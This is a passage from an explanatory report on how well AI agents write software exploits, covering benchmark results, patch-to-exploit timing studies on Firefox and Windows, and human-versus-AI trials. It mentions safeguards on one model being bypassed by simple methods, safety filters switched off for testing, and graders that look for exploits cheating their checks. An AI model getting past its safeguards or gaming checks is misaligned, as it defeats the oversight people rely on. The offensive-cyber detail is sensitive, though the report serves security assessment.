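| Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the agent's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows make up the top tier. The public models mostly failed to get past the sandbox. When Mythos Preview got past it, it usually ran its own code. More turns might not have helped the public models much, since many of their failed runs ended with turns left.

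The type of flaw also mattered more for the weaker models. They did best on flaws in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, and built no primitives from flaws in the just-in-time compiler. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both types.

Allowing three runs per flaw raises the scores. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, the median was two successful runs out of three, so a single run per flaw would therefore have exploited about 9 to 15 of the 41. Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 each on average, or about $25,000 for all 123. That is about $1,400 per flaw exploited.

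Some of these successes could still be remembered exploits, but one case suggests that Mythos Preview did more than recall an answer. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw for which the known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that Lee had once discussed with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and that the two had dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the technique. This case can't rule out memorisation in the other 17, but a remembered exploit would still have needed adapting to get through the three rounds.

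It isn't clear who ran Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. In their own paper, however, Lee and Brumley credit Anthropic only with paying for the use of its models, and attribute all the experiments to themselves. This discrepancy matters less because the model's exploits had to pass the same automatic checks whoever ran it. Outsiders can't check directly because the Mythos Preview transcripts are not public.

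### Was it 18 flaws or 21?

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws. This total combines the main test, in which it succeeded on 18 flaws, with a second test, in which it succeeded on 16. In the second test, the software running the agent also coached it, for instance by telling it to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview must therefore have exploited 13 flaws in both tests, 5 only in the main test and 3 only with coaching.

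Both counts are legitimate, but the larger one is based on six runs per flaw, half of them with coaching. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes all 21 successes to the coached runs and describes the coaching as human hints, though it was automatic. Mythos Preview also happened to get past the sandbox on 21 flaws in the main test, but that is a separate result.

The counts for GPT-5.5 differ as well. Lee and Brumley report one success, when the model ran in OpenAI's own Codex software at only about $10 per run. Cheng and colleagues report two, citing the public leaderboard, most likely because it included results added after Lee and Brumley's paper.

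With coaching, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, but the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. A comparison between two models can therefore depend heavily on the software around them.

### What happens across 898 flaws

ExploitGym covers many more kinds of target, but in less detail. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary user programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. To succeed, an exploit must retrieve a secret value, called a flag, that only unauthorised code can reach. Each agent gets one attempt per flaw.

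When Wang and colleagues turned the mitigations on, they retested each agent only on the flaws it had already exploited without them:

| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, mitigations on | GPT-5.5, mitigations off | GPT-5.5, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
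| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

With the mitigations on, Opus 4.6 fell from 15 successes to none, and GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. Mitigations clearly make exploitation much harder, but these figures may overstate the effect. An agent that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt at the same task, and Wang and colleagues report no second attempt with the mitigations still off, so some of Mythos Preview's 112 lost successes could be due to chance.

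Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. Together, the agents exploited 239 of them, counting some six-hour runs, so at least 27% are exploitable with the mitigations off. Mythos Preview exploited 157, so its success rate on exploitable flaws is between 17% (if all 898 are exploitable) and 66% (if only those 239 are).

This uncertainty also affects comparisons between the benchmarks. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench takes its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, shows the agent the fix, and allows three runs, whereas ExploitGym withholds the fix and includes many crashes found by fuzzers, some of which may not be exploitable. An attacker working on a flaw known to be serious would probably have a success rate closer to 44%, and one trying every crash report in turn would probably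 be closer to 9%.

Both benchmarks run V8 by itself, so neither figure measures how often an agent could take over a whole computer through Chrome. Cheng and colleagues compare full success in ExploitBench to controlling one browser tab. An attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

The kernel results already look out of date. With mitigations on, the best agent in ExploitGym exploited 8 of 193 kernel flaws (4%). In OpenAI's October run on the kernel, also with mitigations on, agents produced about 68 working exploits for every 100 flaws they reproduced. Those agents had no two-hour limit, and they started with more promising flaws because they were looking for ones that would give them root access. Still, the increase is so large that better models probably account for much of it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out after both benchmark papers and would very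 likely do better than the models in the tables.

### When the agent uses a different flaw

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in ExploitGym, but Wang and colleagues count only 157 as successes. For the other 69, it exploited a different flaw from the one it was given. Sometimes an agent found a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it classified the assigned flaw as unexploitable and searched for another.

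An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the count of 226 is a better measure of danger. The count of 157 is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is. The gap between models also depends on which count is used. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, only 16 fewer than Mythos Preview, but it trails by 37 on the stricter count.

This helps to explain a dispute about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. ExploitGym's flag counts support the sceptics, and GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 at most two. The two models were close on many tasks, but in May only Mythos Preview could get past V8's sandbox with any reliability.

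Wang and colleagues had other AI agents read the transcripts and judge which flaw each run had used. They checked these judges against human labels on 58 runs. A judge running GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on all 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56. Both of Claude's mistakes gave credit to a run that had used an unrelated flaw.

For most models, both judges assessed every captured flag and people settled any disagreement. But Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, and Claude was the only judge of those runs. Where people also reviewed runs, Claude wrongly approved 2 of the 28 they rejected. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. The sample is small, but even an error rate several times higher would leave Mythos Preview far ahead of Opus 4.6.

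Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview also had a file of extra instructions that the other agents didn't have, though Cheng and colleagues say all the models had identical prompts. An outsider can't easily judge how much the file helped, because the paper doesn't mention any public transcripts.

The companies' safety filters were off in all these runs. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filter stopped it before it used any tools in 88% of cases, and it made no real progress in the rest. The benchmark therefore measures what the models can do without those filters, and an ordinary customer making the same direct request would have got much less.

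### Two successes against 181

The largest gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's earlier tests on Firefox, which Carlini and colleagues described when they announced Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The 181 successes are runs, not separate flaws. Mythos Preview worked from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Opus 4.6 had found only 112 bugs in the whole browser by then, so Mythos Preview must have exploited some flaws more than once. A model that can reliably exploit one easy flaw can add a success with every further run.

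The ratio of about 90 to 1 is also unstable because Opus 4.6 had so few successes. One more would have lowered the ratio to 60 to 1. In ExploitGym, where each flaw counts once, the ratio between the same two models is about 10 to 1. That is probably a better guide to the general improvement, although it comes from a test with the mitigations off. Anthropic chose the Firefox task, ran both models and counted the successes itself, and it has not published the transcripts.

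### An open model catches up

GLM-5.3 matters more than its leaderboard rank suggests because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer, Z.ai, published the first scores in August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified them.

Z.ai's figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is probably the average share of the 16 capabilities that the model achieved, or about 8.7 per flaw. It can't be the share of flaws exploited in a single count, because no whole number out of 41 gives that percentage. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 capabilities without coaching, according to The Decoder. If the two figures are comparable, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. But the average doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 finished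 an exploit, because a model can achieve many of the 16 capabilities without ever running its own code.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 ExploitGym tasks with a six-hour limit. GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the same family, completed only 4 in Wang and colleagues' test, which had a two-hour limit. The longer limit can't explain much of that rise, because extra time helped Opus 4.6 very little. GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview, which completed more than 130 tasks with a two-hour limit.

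This claim has better outside support than most in the field because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested the GLM models. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on several benchmarks, including ExploitBench, and judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was then about five months old. In September, it assessed GLM-5.3 and described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

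Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strongly capable of building complete exploits without human help. They also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about less protected models, but CAISI had already reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's unusual capability.

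Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested how well GLM-5.3 writes exploits and published a detailed report on 30 October. The institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on simulated attacks with several stages, in which writing an exploit would be at most one step. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

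## How many hours do AI agents need to write an exploit?

An agent that fails on most flaws is still dangerous if it exploits one before the fix reaches users. In 2026 two research groups measured how quickly agents can do this. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview recent patches for Firefox and Windows, and its successful exploits took between one and about 18 hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the public record of changes to Firefox, and the model built complete attacks on the browser in under two days each. Anthropic concluded that work that used to take experts weeks now takes hours. There is good evidence for the agents' times, but the evidence for how long experts take is much weaker because nobody timed an expert on the same patches.

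### From a Firefox patch to an exploit

Patch diffing means working back from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Until recently, this was slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do it.

They started with 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla shipped in Firefox 148 and 149 in February and March 2026. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because the browser downloads its own updates. Even so, the median fix was in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before users received it in a release.

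For each patch, the agent received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and two copies of the engine, one with the flaw and one without. The researchers removed the regression test. Developers add these tests to make sure a bug doesn't come back, but a test can also show an attacker how to trigger the bug. The agent had a shell and a text editor but no internet access.

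Each model first had to write a PoC that crashed the old engine but not the patched one. It had three attempts per patch, of up to three million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 patches. Its quickest PoC took about 12 minutes, 13 took no more than 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. Opus 4.8 reached its total of 11 in about 80 minutes, and the older Opus 4.5 managed only 2.

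According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*, Opus 4.8 produced its first proof of concept in eight minutes, four minutes sooner than Mythos Preview, though a single best time is a poor way to compare models.

The second job was to turn the crash into an exploit. The agent started from the quickest PoC for each flaw and had to read a random secret from a file that a script in the engine can't normally reach. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour, including the time for the PoC, and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each.

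The 12-hour figure for eight exploits assumes that work on every flaw began at once. Xiao and colleagues took the best time for each flaw and sorted the flaws from fastest to slowest, so the slowest of the eight took about 12 hours by itself. The test allowed three attempts per flaw at each stage, for a total of 54 attempts at a PoC and 42 at an exploit. Someone running a single agent would wait far longer for the same eight exploits.

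### Windows, without the source code

Patch diffing is harder on Windows because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The agent had to work from the compiled program files and a decompiler's rough reconstruction of the source, which lacks most of the names that make code readable. It also had Microsoft's short public advisory on each flaw.

Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. Every model they tested was trained on data from before 2026, so memorised exploits can't explain the results. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account gain SYSTEM access, which is full control of the machine. The agent could test its programs on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows.

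To grade an attempt, the researchers' software recompiled the agent's program, ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh virtual machine, and checked whether that account had gained SYSTEM access. A language model then checked that the exploit used the assigned flaw and looked for cheating, such as replacing the command that reports the current account.

Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. The first crash took 31 minutes. The model gained SYSTEM access through eight flaws for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. All eight exploits were ready within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek. No other model gained SYSTEM access, though Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

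Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the $15,700 includes failed attempts. If it does, and the $2,200 for the crashes is a separate bill, each exploit cost about $2,240. If it doesn't, the cost was higher, perhaps much higher, since 13 flaws yielded nothing. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the test system.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely, or less likely, to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 13 of those 14. Crashes alone are weak evidence against the ratings, but Mythos Preview also gained SYSTEM access through a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues reasonably suggest that ratings based on what human researchers can do may need to change.

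### Did expert-weeks become hours?

According to Xiao and colleagues, software companies plan their updates on the assumption that turning a patch into an exploit takes "expert-weeks". Their evidence comes from past incidents. In 2017 the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. Of the 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

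These intervals don't measure working time, because they also include waiting and, for actual attacks, delivery. WannaCry is an especially bad baseline because its main exploit existed before the patch. The US National Security Agency had reportedly written it, and hackers leaked it a month after Microsoft's fix, so hardly any of the 59 days can have gone into writing it.

The RAND median of 22 calendar days comes closer to measuring exploit development time, but those developers usually had no patch to guide them. Nobody timed how long a person takes to write exploits from the patches in Anthropic's study.

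The most serious problem with the "weeks to hours" claim is that it could mean a speedup of 3 or of 160. If an expert needed one 40-hour week for each of the eight Firefox exploits, the speedup would be about 40 for the fastest exploit and a little over 3 for the slowest. If each one took four weeks, the speedups would be about 160 and 13. Agents would be faster than the expert in all of these cases, but an expert might need only a day for the easiest flaw, which would make that speedup smaller.

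Taking the best of three attempts makes the typical run look faster than it is, but this is a smaller problem because an attacker can also run three agents in parallel. If run times followed an exponential distribution, like the gaps between random events, the average run would take three times as long as the fastest of three. The slowest Firefox exploit would then take 36 hours instead of 12, which is still much less than a month. Xiao and colleagues also gave three of the models 50 attempts per patch at the PoC stage. Mythos Preview triggered a crash for seven of the 18 flaws in every attempt, so those results didn't depend on luck, but they report no such test for the exploits.

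Ten Firefox flaws and 13 Windows flaws yielded no exploit. Mythos Preview crashed the engine through six of the Firefox flaws and made no progress on the other four. Some of these flaws may be impossible to exploit, and others may need more than three million tokens. A maintainer therefore can't conclude that an exploit for one particular patch will appear within a few hours.

An attacker, however, can usually choose among several patches. If each has an 8 in 18 chance of yielding an exploit, and the chances are independent, then the chance that at least one of five does so is

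1 − (10/18)⁵ ≈ 0.95

So a success rate below half gives users little protection when fixes arrive in batches. The historical baselines leave out failures too.

A bigger weakness of the Firefox test is that, like ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it used only the JavaScript engine. An attacker would need a second exploit to escape the browser's sandbox, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The one-hour exploit would therefore be only the first part of an attack on a Firefox user, and the test didn't measure how long the rest would take. The Windows result doesn't have this problem because the agent gained full control of a real system, though an attacker would first need an ordinary account on the machine.

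Xiao and colleagues also told the agent which code change to study, and the severity rating confirmed that the change fixed a vulnerability. An attacker watching Mozilla's public code would first have to find that change among the ordinary ones. This help matters less for Windows, because Microsoft publishes an advisory for each flaw along with the patch.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. In June 2026 the best model could turn some patches into exploits within a day, and the Windows exploits were full privilege escalations. An exploit could therefore be ready before some devices are patched, since Microsoft's Autopatch service takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices in a fleet and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

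But the study's results do not fully support its conclusion that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can turn a month's worth of patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". The eight Windows exploits took up to 18 hours, the agent produced no exploit for most of the Windows flaws, and security specialists had built the system the agent worked in.

### An outside test on the whole browser

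Epoch AI's test came less than five months after Anthropic's and covers some of what that test left out. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and four colleagues gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and the information that was public when that version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to their accounts.

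Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements when it adds them to the public code. Cornelißen (2026) says in the German news report *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the researchers first told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. The model then worked without help, picking out the changes that mattered for security and deciding which flaws to combine.

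GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. In one attempt, it noticed an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file, so the model added more stages. It diagnosed crashes and dropped approaches that didn't work until opening the page was enough to access the file.

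*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report, says the model needed 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack. Ament and colleagues say, more narrowly, that their fastest attempt took 12 hours and that they allowed at most 48. Every success must fall within that range, but the upper figure is the experiment's time limit, and the range doesn't show how long a typical attack took.

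Once everything was in place, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests, or at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. A first-time attacker would pay more than $1,000, though probably less than a research group that was also designing an experiment.

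The six versions were three main releases and one small update to each, so they were not six independent tests. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw that let the model get past Firefox's protections. Cornelißen reports that the model rediscovered this flaw by itself in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October after a report from Ament and colleagues, who expect similar attacks to be considerably harder now. The perfect score may therefore have depended heavily on this one flaw.

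Because the second flaw was a zero-day, GLM-5.3 spent part of the 12 hours finding and exploiting it. That makes the time more impressive, but a poor measure of how long it takes to exploit an N-day.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Ament and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The model's developer | An outside organisation |
| Model | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3, open-weight |
| Starting point | One known security patch at a time | All public changes, with the security fixes unmarked |
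| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine; the Windows kernel | The whole Firefox browser |
| Successes | 8 of 18 Firefox flaws; 8 of 21 Windows flaws | 6 of 6 Firefox versions |
| Time | 1 to 12 hours (Firefox); up to 18 hours (Windows) | 12 hours at best, with a limit of 48 |
| Cost per success | About $2,000 (Windows) | About $1,000, after more than $100,000 in total spending |

The success rates measure different things. Xiao and colleagues counted flaws, while Ament and colleagues counted browser versions, and the model needed only one working combination of flaws for each version. Epoch's result is strong independent support for the general claim that agents can turn public fixes into attacks before users have the update, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's times. It also removes two objections to the Firefox half of Anthropic's study, since GLM-5.3 had to find the relevant fixes itself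 and escape the sandbox.

Epoch did all this with GLM-5.3, which was probably a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The longer time limit presumably made up for some of the difference. Because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview protected Firefox users from this kind of attack for a few months at most. No provider's safeguards interrupted Epoch's work. The researchers had told the model that it was taking part in a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do.

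Anyday Security, which offers such exploits to defenders for testing, claims in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) that GLM-5.3 works from patches at an even lower cost, a median of $25.42. However, its headline count of more than 200 exploited flaws includes some that the model only used to crash the software.

### Why the same method failed on Chrome

Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome, without success. They spent about the same in total on Firefox and produced six attacks. Comparing these totals is fairer than comparing the whole Chrome budget with the $1,000 cost of a single Firefox attack, which would make Chrome look at least a hundred times harder.

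Chrome may well be harder to attack, but the researchers don't consider this failure strong evidence that it is safe from such models, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have worked. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* describes a test in which a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, was the only one to produce a complete exploit chain for Chrome, using 2.1 billion tokens. Hacktron is a security vendor, and its test may not have required stealing a file from an ordinary visitor, as Epoch's did. Still, Epoch's failure doesn't establish a limit on AI agents in general.

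### Can updates arrive faster than exploits?

Both browsers now ship updates every week (168 hours). That interval is much longer than any of the times in these studies, but a fix that enters the public code the day before a release gives an attacker only 24 hours.

Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, a Russian news report, says Mozilla has also gone back to keeping regression tests secret until users have the patch. That should slow attackers down, but secrecy won't stop the best models, since Mythos Preview wrote its eight exploits without those tests. The report adds that Mozilla plans to release fixes for different browser layers at different times. An attacker who learned about a JavaScript engine flaw from one patch would then have to find a way out of the sandbox without help from another. GLM-5.3 did something similar with its unpublished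 flaw, but every extra search takes time.

AI has also increased the number of patches that attackers can study. Since February, when Mozilla began using the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI to look for bugs, it has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Each fix shows attackers where to look for a flaw on machines that haven't been updated. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found. People outside research groups are also building systems that turn patches into exploits. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had discovered one such framework.

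### Why exploit writing suits automation

Heelan's January 2026 experiment on QuickJS offers an explanation for why agents became good at writing exploits so quickly. According to *Anamnesis*, the published code and write-up, the agents began with a bug report and a working proof of concept, so they skipped the stage that took Mythos Preview 12 minutes to three hours in Firefox. An earlier agent of Heelan's had found the flaw, a zero-day, and there was no public exploit for the agents to copy.

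Heelan set six challenges with different goals and mitigations, and gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ten runs each. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. Most challenges took less than an hour. A limit of 30 million tokens per run, about $30 with Opus 4.5, was enough for all but the hardest.

That last challenge combined memory randomisation, a sandbox, hardware protection against redirecting the program, and a version of QuickJS without its usual functions for handling files. GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The added mitigations made the work take at least three times as long as on most of the other challenges, but they didn't prevent it. The agents used known gaps in the mitigations, as human exploit developers usually do, and found no new way to break them. However, Heelan could find no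 published example of GPT-5.2's overall solution.

These times can't be used to estimate how long a browser exploit would take. QuickJS has less than a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan warns that nobody can be sure agents will succeed against the larger targets until someone spends the tokens to try. In ExploitGym, turning on mitigations eliminated most of the agents' successes.

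Heelan attributes the results to two conditions that make a task suitable for what he calls industrialisation, where the amount of work done depends on how many tokens an organisation can buy and no longer on how many experts it employs. The agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and it must have a fast and accurate way to check whether it has found one. Exploit writing meets the second condition unusually well because a script can do the checking. In one challenge, the agent had to make the QuickJS interpreter start another program that would connect to a waiting listener. The interpreter had no legitimate way to do that, so a connection proved that the exploit worked.

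This is why a low success rate needn't matter much. If an agent fails nine times out of ten, a script can discard the nine failures without a person looking at them.

The checks need care, as Anthropic's precautions against cheating suggest, and they cover only what someone has thought to test. A script could also check reliability by running the exploit on many configurations, but neither Anthropic's times nor Heelan's include that work.

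An automatic check also doesn't guarantee that more tokens will produce a solution. Heelan accepts that the model must first be good enough to make sensible decisions during the search. Epoch's Chrome test is an example of what can happen when it isn't. GLM-5.3 could have checked a successful attack on Chrome as easily as one on Firefox, but spending $100,000 didn't produce a successful Chrome attack.

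In January, Heelan asked AI companies to spend billions of tokens on real targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox and to publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. OpenAI's Linux run and the two Firefox studies have since largely met that request, and the numbers were well above zero.

Heelan was more cautious about the rest of an attack. An agent can fail repeatedly while writing an exploit offline, but a single mistake inside someone's network may get it detected and end the operation. That argument still makes sense, though agents have already got through these stages at least once. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in August in which one operator's agents went from an empty workspace to their first break-in at a real victim in under four hours.

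## How do AI times compare with human times on the same tasks?

Anthropic's and Epoch AI's timed runs had no human baseline, but several other studies have given people and AI systems the same security tasks. In one, some teams with AI were slightly slower than similar teams without it. In another, the best agents were about seven times as fast as skilled analysts. Few of the tasks involved writing an exploit for real software.

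### A randomised trial with 2025 chatbots

The best-designed of these studies is a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people below the level of expert hackers, some of them novices and others with a technical background. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps that made up a complete attack. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI chatbots running models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

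On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

These differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. A rough calculation shows why. If the two skill levels were equally common, each of the four groups had about 39 people. If 20% of the novices finished without AI and 38% with it, the margin of error on that 18-point gap would be about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to almost 40 points.

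The speed figures also cover only the people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the finishers, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose two of ten novices finish without AI, in 3 and 5 hours. In a similar group with AI, the two strongest finish in 2 and 3 hours, and two weaker novices who would have failed without it finish in 7 and 8. The average finishing time rises from 4 hours to 5, so AI appears to have slowed people down even though it helped all four finishers.

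If everyone who failed is counted as taking eight hours, the time limit, the average falls from 7.2 hours without AI to 6.8 with it. Comparing only finishers can also overstate the speedup. If AI led some slow workers to give up, the finishers' average would fall without anyone working faster. More novices finished with AI in the RAND trial, so the figure of 2.2 is perhaps more likely to be too low than too high, but with a sample this small it could also be mostly chance.

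AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Such help can increase the number of people who finish, even if it doesn't make skilled people any faster.

The chatbots also refused requests from half of the AI users, and 40% of those users had to follow up at least three times. The recorded times therefore include time spent dealing with refusals, which an attacker using a less restricted model would save.

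### The same challenges with agents

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

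The trial's participants had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges. The agents were therefore more than eight times as fast as almost every participant on those challenges. This comparison applies only to people without expert skills. An experienced penetration tester, whom organisations pay to break into their systems, might have finished in an hour or two.

The models in the follow-up were newer than those in the trial, and they worked as agents instead of chatbots. An agent runs commands and reads the results itself, while a novice using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type in the commands and report back. The follow-up can't separate the effects of these two changes. That would require running the old models as agents or giving people the new ones as chatbots.

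A student contest suggests that the switch to agents mattered a good deal. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, held a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges, so no model could have memorised the answers. They studied 41 students with access to a chat assistant. Poor prompting and missing context, rather than the model's reasoning, often held the students back.

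Agents working alone on the same challenges avoided that problem. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96. Tang and colleagues say the strong agents needed only about a fifth of the human teams' cumulative running time. The agents and the teams solved different sets of challenges, so this isn't quite a fivefold speedup. Many of the students were also using AI, so the human times don't show how long people take without it.

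RAND's follow-up had no new participants and no control group, so it is not a second randomised trial. It compares the agents with people who had used older tools months earlier. It measures what the agents can do, but not how much faster a person becomes by using one. One of the models also used progress that a different model had already made on the target system, so at least one attempt didn't start from scratch.

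Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems likely given how simple the prompts were, though no novices tried it. A novice might not notice, for example, that a process had got stuck.

### What a time horizon measures

Randomised trials are so slow that the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear. A quicker method is to estimate once how long each task takes a human expert, then test every new model on the same tasks. This gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for programming tasks.

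Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Researchers fit a curve to this decline, which commonly has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

Suppose h is one hour and b is 1. The model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a 15-minute task, a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so anyone comparing two published horizons needs to check that both use the same success rate.

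AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to those in AISI's test.

The 16 minutes are the expert's time. Sonnet 4.5 might take 4 minutes on such a task, a speedup of 4, or 32 minutes, half the expert's speed, and its horizon would be the same either way. A model whose horizon doubles can do tasks that take experts longer, but it may be no quicker at the ones it could already do. Calculating a speedup also requires the model's running time, including its failed attempts.

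### How fast the horizons have grown

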